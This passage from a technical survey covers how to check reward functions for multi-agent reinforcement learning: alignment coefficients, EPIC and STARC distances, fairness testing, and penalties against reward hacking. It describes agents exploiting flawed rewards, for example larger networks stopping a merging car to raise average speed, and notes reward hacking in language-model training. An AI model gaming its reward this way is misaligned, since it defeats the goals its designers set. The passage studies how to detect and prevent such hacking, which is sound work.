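$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

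X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Four episodes make six pairs. When the delivery reward has a penalty of 5, the two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. With a penalty of 15, the coefficient is 1.

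The same formula works for gambles, with average returns in place of single ones. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an average return of 4, while a parked car has a return of 0. A person would probably prefer the parked car, so including this gamble in the ranking exposes a fault in the reward that ranking only certain outcomes would miss.

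In one study, 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning chose the better of two rewards for an agent that needs food and water in a small grid. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. The "expert" ranking came from the task's measure of success, so the study did not test what happens when an expert's judgement is inconsistent or wrong. The time comparison also left out the work of producing a ranking.

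In a harder task from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20% if not. But the groups had just six and five members, and the second group's standard error of 0.20 implies that one person's reward succeeded almost every time while the other four rewards almost never did. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also developed a way to learn a reward that maximises a smooth version of the coefficient.

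The coefficient can also save computing time. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write many rewards for a racing game and used the coefficient to discard poor candidates before training. The comparisons came from a second model's judgements of agents trained in earlier rounds, so the filter could not be used in the first round. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of trained policies, partly because the coefficient assesses the ranking of all episodes, not only the best ones.

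Errors among the highest-reward episodes matter most, because training steers agents towards those episodes, but the coefficient counts all pairs equally and can hide these errors. Suppose a designer ranks 100 episodes, and the reward gives the same order, except that it puts the worst episode first. The coefficient is still 0.96, because only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order. The coefficient can also be high when the reward omits a whole goal. Without its fairness term, the delivery reward with a penalty of 15 still has a coefficient of 0.91, because it ties one pair and orders the other five correctly. The designer should therefore look at the individual disagreements, especially those near the top of the ranking.

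Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the episodes in each pair start from the same state, or from the same random mix of states. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting. An agent that starts 3 units away and reaches the goal gains 3 from the shaping, while one that starts 1 unit away gains only 1. This difference could reverse the order of the two episodes, even though the shaping adds the same amount to all episodes that reach the goal from the same start.

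### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If a trusted reward already exists, a designer can compare a new one with it directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because two rewards can have very different values but favour the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores potential-based differences. It first adjusts the reward for each move from state s to s′ by action a:

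$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every move out of s. It also lowers the average that the formula subtracts, by the same amount, so the change cancels out. A change in the potential of s′ cancels in a similar way.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A small distance limits how much return the best policy for one reward can lose under the other, as long as the chosen set includes the moves those policies make.

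*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) showed that EPIC cannot bound this loss as a share of the range of possible returns. STARC distances also account for the environment's dynamics. If an action has several possible results, shifting reward between them without changing the average does not change these distances, because it does not affect any policy's expected return. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

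The researchers compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and lost return was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance and 0.87 for another version of STARC. The estimates were much rougher for a simulated robot arm. The distance between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates were in the right order, but a designer could not have used them to confirm that the two rewards were equivalent.

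### Reward distances in a team

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues leave the multi-agent case to future work. If one controller chose every robot's action to maximise a shared reward, the team would count as a single agent and their theory would apply directly. Applying it to robots that learn separately raises three difficulties.

A distance of zero between two reward functions does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, as the good and bad potentials in the coordination game showed. At most, it guarantees that both have the same set of equilibria, which Lu and colleagues proved for potential-based shaping.

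A small distance between two reward functions guarantees less with several agents than with one. Suppose agent 1 earns 1.01 for helping agent 2, 1.00 for working alone and 0 for doing nothing, while agent 2 earns 10 if it gets help and 0 otherwise. If the designer lowers the reward for helping to 0.99, agent 1's old and new rewards have a correlation above 0.999. But agent 1 now works alone, and agent 2's reward falls from 10 to 0. The single-agent guarantee limits agent 1's loss but not agent 2's. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes the underlying point that an agent faces a single-agent problem only while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

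EPIC and STARC both treat a reward and its double as equivalent. If a team maximises the sum of its members' rewards, doubling one robot's reward doubles its weight in that sum, but neither method registers a change in the robot's own reward. The designer should therefore compare the team's total reward as well as the individual ones. Either method can handle a reward that depends on past events, such as Fair-MARL's fairness term, only if the state includes those events.

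### What to measure during training

Trained behaviour can be misleading evidence about whether a reward is correct. Gleave and colleagues point out that agents may behave badly under a correct reward because the learning algorithm failed. They may also behave well under a wrong reward. For example, if a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, an agent whose reward ranks A first but C above B will still choose A. The fault appears only when A is unavailable, as may happen on a new map.

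The designer should log each reward term and each outcome measure separately throughout training, including each term's total over the episode, because small amounts per step add up. It is a warning sign if the combined reward rises while an outcome gets worse, as happened when Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on equal rewards. Logs cannot show behaviour that nobody thought to measure, such as the loitering in Fair-MARL.

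Removing terms one at a time shows what each contributes when the others are present, so it can miss two terms that have the same effect. Suppose a team succeeds in 80% of episodes with every term, 79% without its loop penalty, 78% without its stagnation penalty and 40% without both. Each penalty looks nearly useless when removed alone, but the team needs one of them. For a reward with five terms, testing the full version and every removal of one or two terms takes 16 versions, or 80 training runs with five random seeds each. The DISPATCH ablation covered only two variants, one of which changed several things at once.

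The designer can also test the guidance terms by removing them all after training and letting the agents continue to learn. If the guidance did not change which policy is best, a team that had found that policy should keep it. A team stuck on a poor policy might also keep it, so stable behaviour is weaker evidence about the guidance than a change would be.

A sweep repeats training with different weights, preferably scaled by factors such as 0.1, 1 and 10, and plots the outcome measures against each other. This can reveal a sudden jump from one kind of behaviour to another. But a sweep of a weighted sum cannot find balanced policies that are not optimal under any set of weights, as the section on racing drones explained.

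Sweeps can also encourage designers to fit the reward to one training setup. In all eight driving papers whose authors described their process to Knox and colleagues, the designers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory. The resulting weights may suit only one learning algorithm or training length. Knox and colleagues accept such tuning for guidance terms, but advise changing the goal terms only when the designer learns something from the behaviour about what the goal should be. A final test on maps and random seeds not used in the tuning gives some protection against overfitting.

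### Changing the team and testing for deviations

The same reward can make a higher collision risk acceptable as the team grows. Suppose each robot earns 10 for finishing and loses 20 if it collides with another, and the team maximises the total. A collision between two robots subtracts 40 from the total, while N robots add 10N by finishing. If robots can still finish after a collision, working scores better than staying parked whenever the chance of one collision is below N/4. That limit is 50% for two robots, but a team of five gains by working even if a collision is certain. Averaging over the robots instead of adding doesn't change the limit, because it divides both amounts by N. The designer should therefore repeat this calculation for every team size, as well as testing the trained policies.

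The designer can test whether one agent gains by deviating by freezing the policies of all the others and training that agent alone to maximise its own reward. A higher return means the team was not at a Nash equilibrium. The designer then checks the outcome measures to see whether the deviation matters. The circling robot in the Fair-MARL example would earn a higher return but arrive later. If the new policy improves the outcomes too, the original team had not finished learning.

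A retrained agent that learned badly may miss a gain that exists, so the result is only a lower limit on what a deviation could earn. The test also misses cases where two agents gain only if both change at once, as with the pair on the safe route in the coordination game.

### Searching for unfair episodes

Average results can hide rare situations in which a team treats one member badly. FairTest, by Wang and Xie, searches for such situations in a trained team. It starts with ordinary episodes and ranks them using a classifier trained on earlier episodes, which estimates the probability that each episode is fair, and the agents' Q-values, which show how close the agents were to choosing different actions. When those choices were close, a small change may greatly alter how the episode turns out.

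The search then creates new episodes from the most promising ones. It may restart an episode from a random step with slightly altered positions and speeds, or join the beginning of one episode to the end of another that passes through a similar situation. An episode counts as a failure if Jain's index of the agents' rewards is 0.80 or lower (0.67 or lower in the foraging task).

Wang and Xie tested three-agent teams trained with IQL, in which each agent learns its own Q-values, and teams trained with QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values during training. The table gives the average number of failures over ten runs. GMT is an existing method that generates unfamiliar starting situations.

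| Task | Training | Random testing | GMT | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | IQL | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Covering landmarks | QMIX | 96 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Foraging | IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Foraging | QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
| Chasing prey | IQL | 883 | 499 | 4,523 |
| Chasing prey | QMIX | 433 | 273 | 1,931 |

The stated budget was 18,000 episodes per method, but FairTest reports more than 18,000 failures in foraging. The budget apparently leaves out the 7,500 candidate episodes that FairTest runs at the start of each of its three rounds. If so, these add 22,500 episodes, and FairTest had about 40,500 in total. If random testing had run that many episodes and found failures at the same rate as before, it would still have found only about half as many as FairTest in the chase with QMIX, and 44% as many with IQL. In the landmark task, however, GMT would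 have found more failures than FairTest.

Most of FairTest's advantage came from choosing which episodes to pursue. In the chase with IQL, an unguided search found 908 failures, and a search guided by all three of FairTest's scores (the two predictions and the measured index) found 1,046. Ranking the candidates before pursuing them raised the count to 4,523.

Random testing gives a better estimate of how often a team is unfair in normal use than FairTest's counts do, because FairTest deliberately searches for unfair episodes. For teams trained with IQL, about 0.5% of random episodes were failures in the landmark task, 5% in the chase and 26% in foraging. A designer needs both the failure rate and examples of what goes wrong.

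The method is also weak for composite rewards because it measures the fairness of rewards, which may include guidance terms. A reward shared by the whole team would always give a perfect index. Measuring the fairness of deliveries or waiting times instead would bring the test closer to the intended goal. The designer should also track the total, which Jain's index ignores.

### Why passing every check is not proof

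Skalse, Howe and colleagues, who defined hackable pairs in 2022 as described in the first section, also proved that unhackable pairs are rare. If every randomised policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same return.

A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it makes each move, with later moves discounted and the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which changing behaviour increases return. Unless the directions for the composite reward and the intended goal effectively coincide, some small change in behaviour will raise the return under one and lower it under the other. In a team, this applies to each agent while the others' policies stay fixed.

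According to *STARC*, two rewards rank all policies the same way only if they differ by potential-based shaping, changes of scale, or shifts that average out over random outcomes. Adding almost any other term therefore makes the pair hackable. The theorem doesn't measure how much of the intended reward an agent would lose by exploiting the difference. A weight of 0.999 instead of 1 on one goal can make a pair hackable while causing almost no loss, so the size of the possible loss matters more to a designer than whether the pair is hackable.

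A check may also miss flaws in the reward that agents exploit only once they become capable enough. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the size of the agents' networks, their training time and the precision of their actions and observations. More capable agents often earned more of the training reward and less of the true reward, and in some cases the true reward fell abruptly as capability increased.

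In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all cars, while the goal was a short average journey time. Smaller networks learned to let a car merge onto the motorway. Larger ones learned to stop it on the slip road, because merging slowed the cars already on the motorway, which were more numerous. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey. Tests with small networks would have missed the problem, so a designer has to repeat the checks whenever the agents become larger or train for longer. A designer could have found this fault before training by ranking two episodes by hand, one with the merging car moving and one with it stopped.

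### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a remedy in *Correlated Proxies*. As the first section explained, they start from a base policy under which the training reward and the true reward are correlated. Optimisation weakens that correlation by taking the agent to situations that the base policy rarely visits. They therefore penalise the distance between the two policies' visits to states and actions, and prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

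$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{train}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each Δ is the improvement in average reward per step over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The correlation is r, and χ² measures how far the visits have shifted.

The proof splits the training reward into one part that follows the true reward and another that is unrelated to it under the base policy. The unrelated part can contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the improvement, and the rest must come from the true reward. These examples use a correlation of 0.8.

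| Improvement in training reward | Shift in visits (χ²) | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | At least +0.50 |
| 2 | 9 | At least +0.25 |
| 3 | 36 | No worse than −0.75 |

The policy with the most training reward has the weakest guarantee. Language-model training commonly penalises changes in action probabilities instead of changes in how often the policy visits each situation. Small changes in those probabilities can add up and lead the policy into very different situations later. In four realistic settings, including language-model training, penalising the shift in visits prevented reward hacking more effectively than penalising the shift in action probabilities.

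For a robot team, the base policy could be a hand-written controller or a policy trained without the suspect reward term. The separate logs of reward and outcomes would give an estimate of r. Measuring the shift in visits is harder, because the number of joint situations grows quickly with the number of robots. The penalty discourages good new strategies as well as bad ones, so a poor base policy limits how much the team can improve.

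*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives a reward less weight where several learned value estimates disagree or where human ratings vary. In tests with single agents and simulated raters, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. It relies on the estimates or ratings disagreeing where the reward is wrong. Fair-MARL's fairness formula always gives the same score for the same distances, so raters who applied it would agree, and their ratings would not reveal that wasted travel raises the score.
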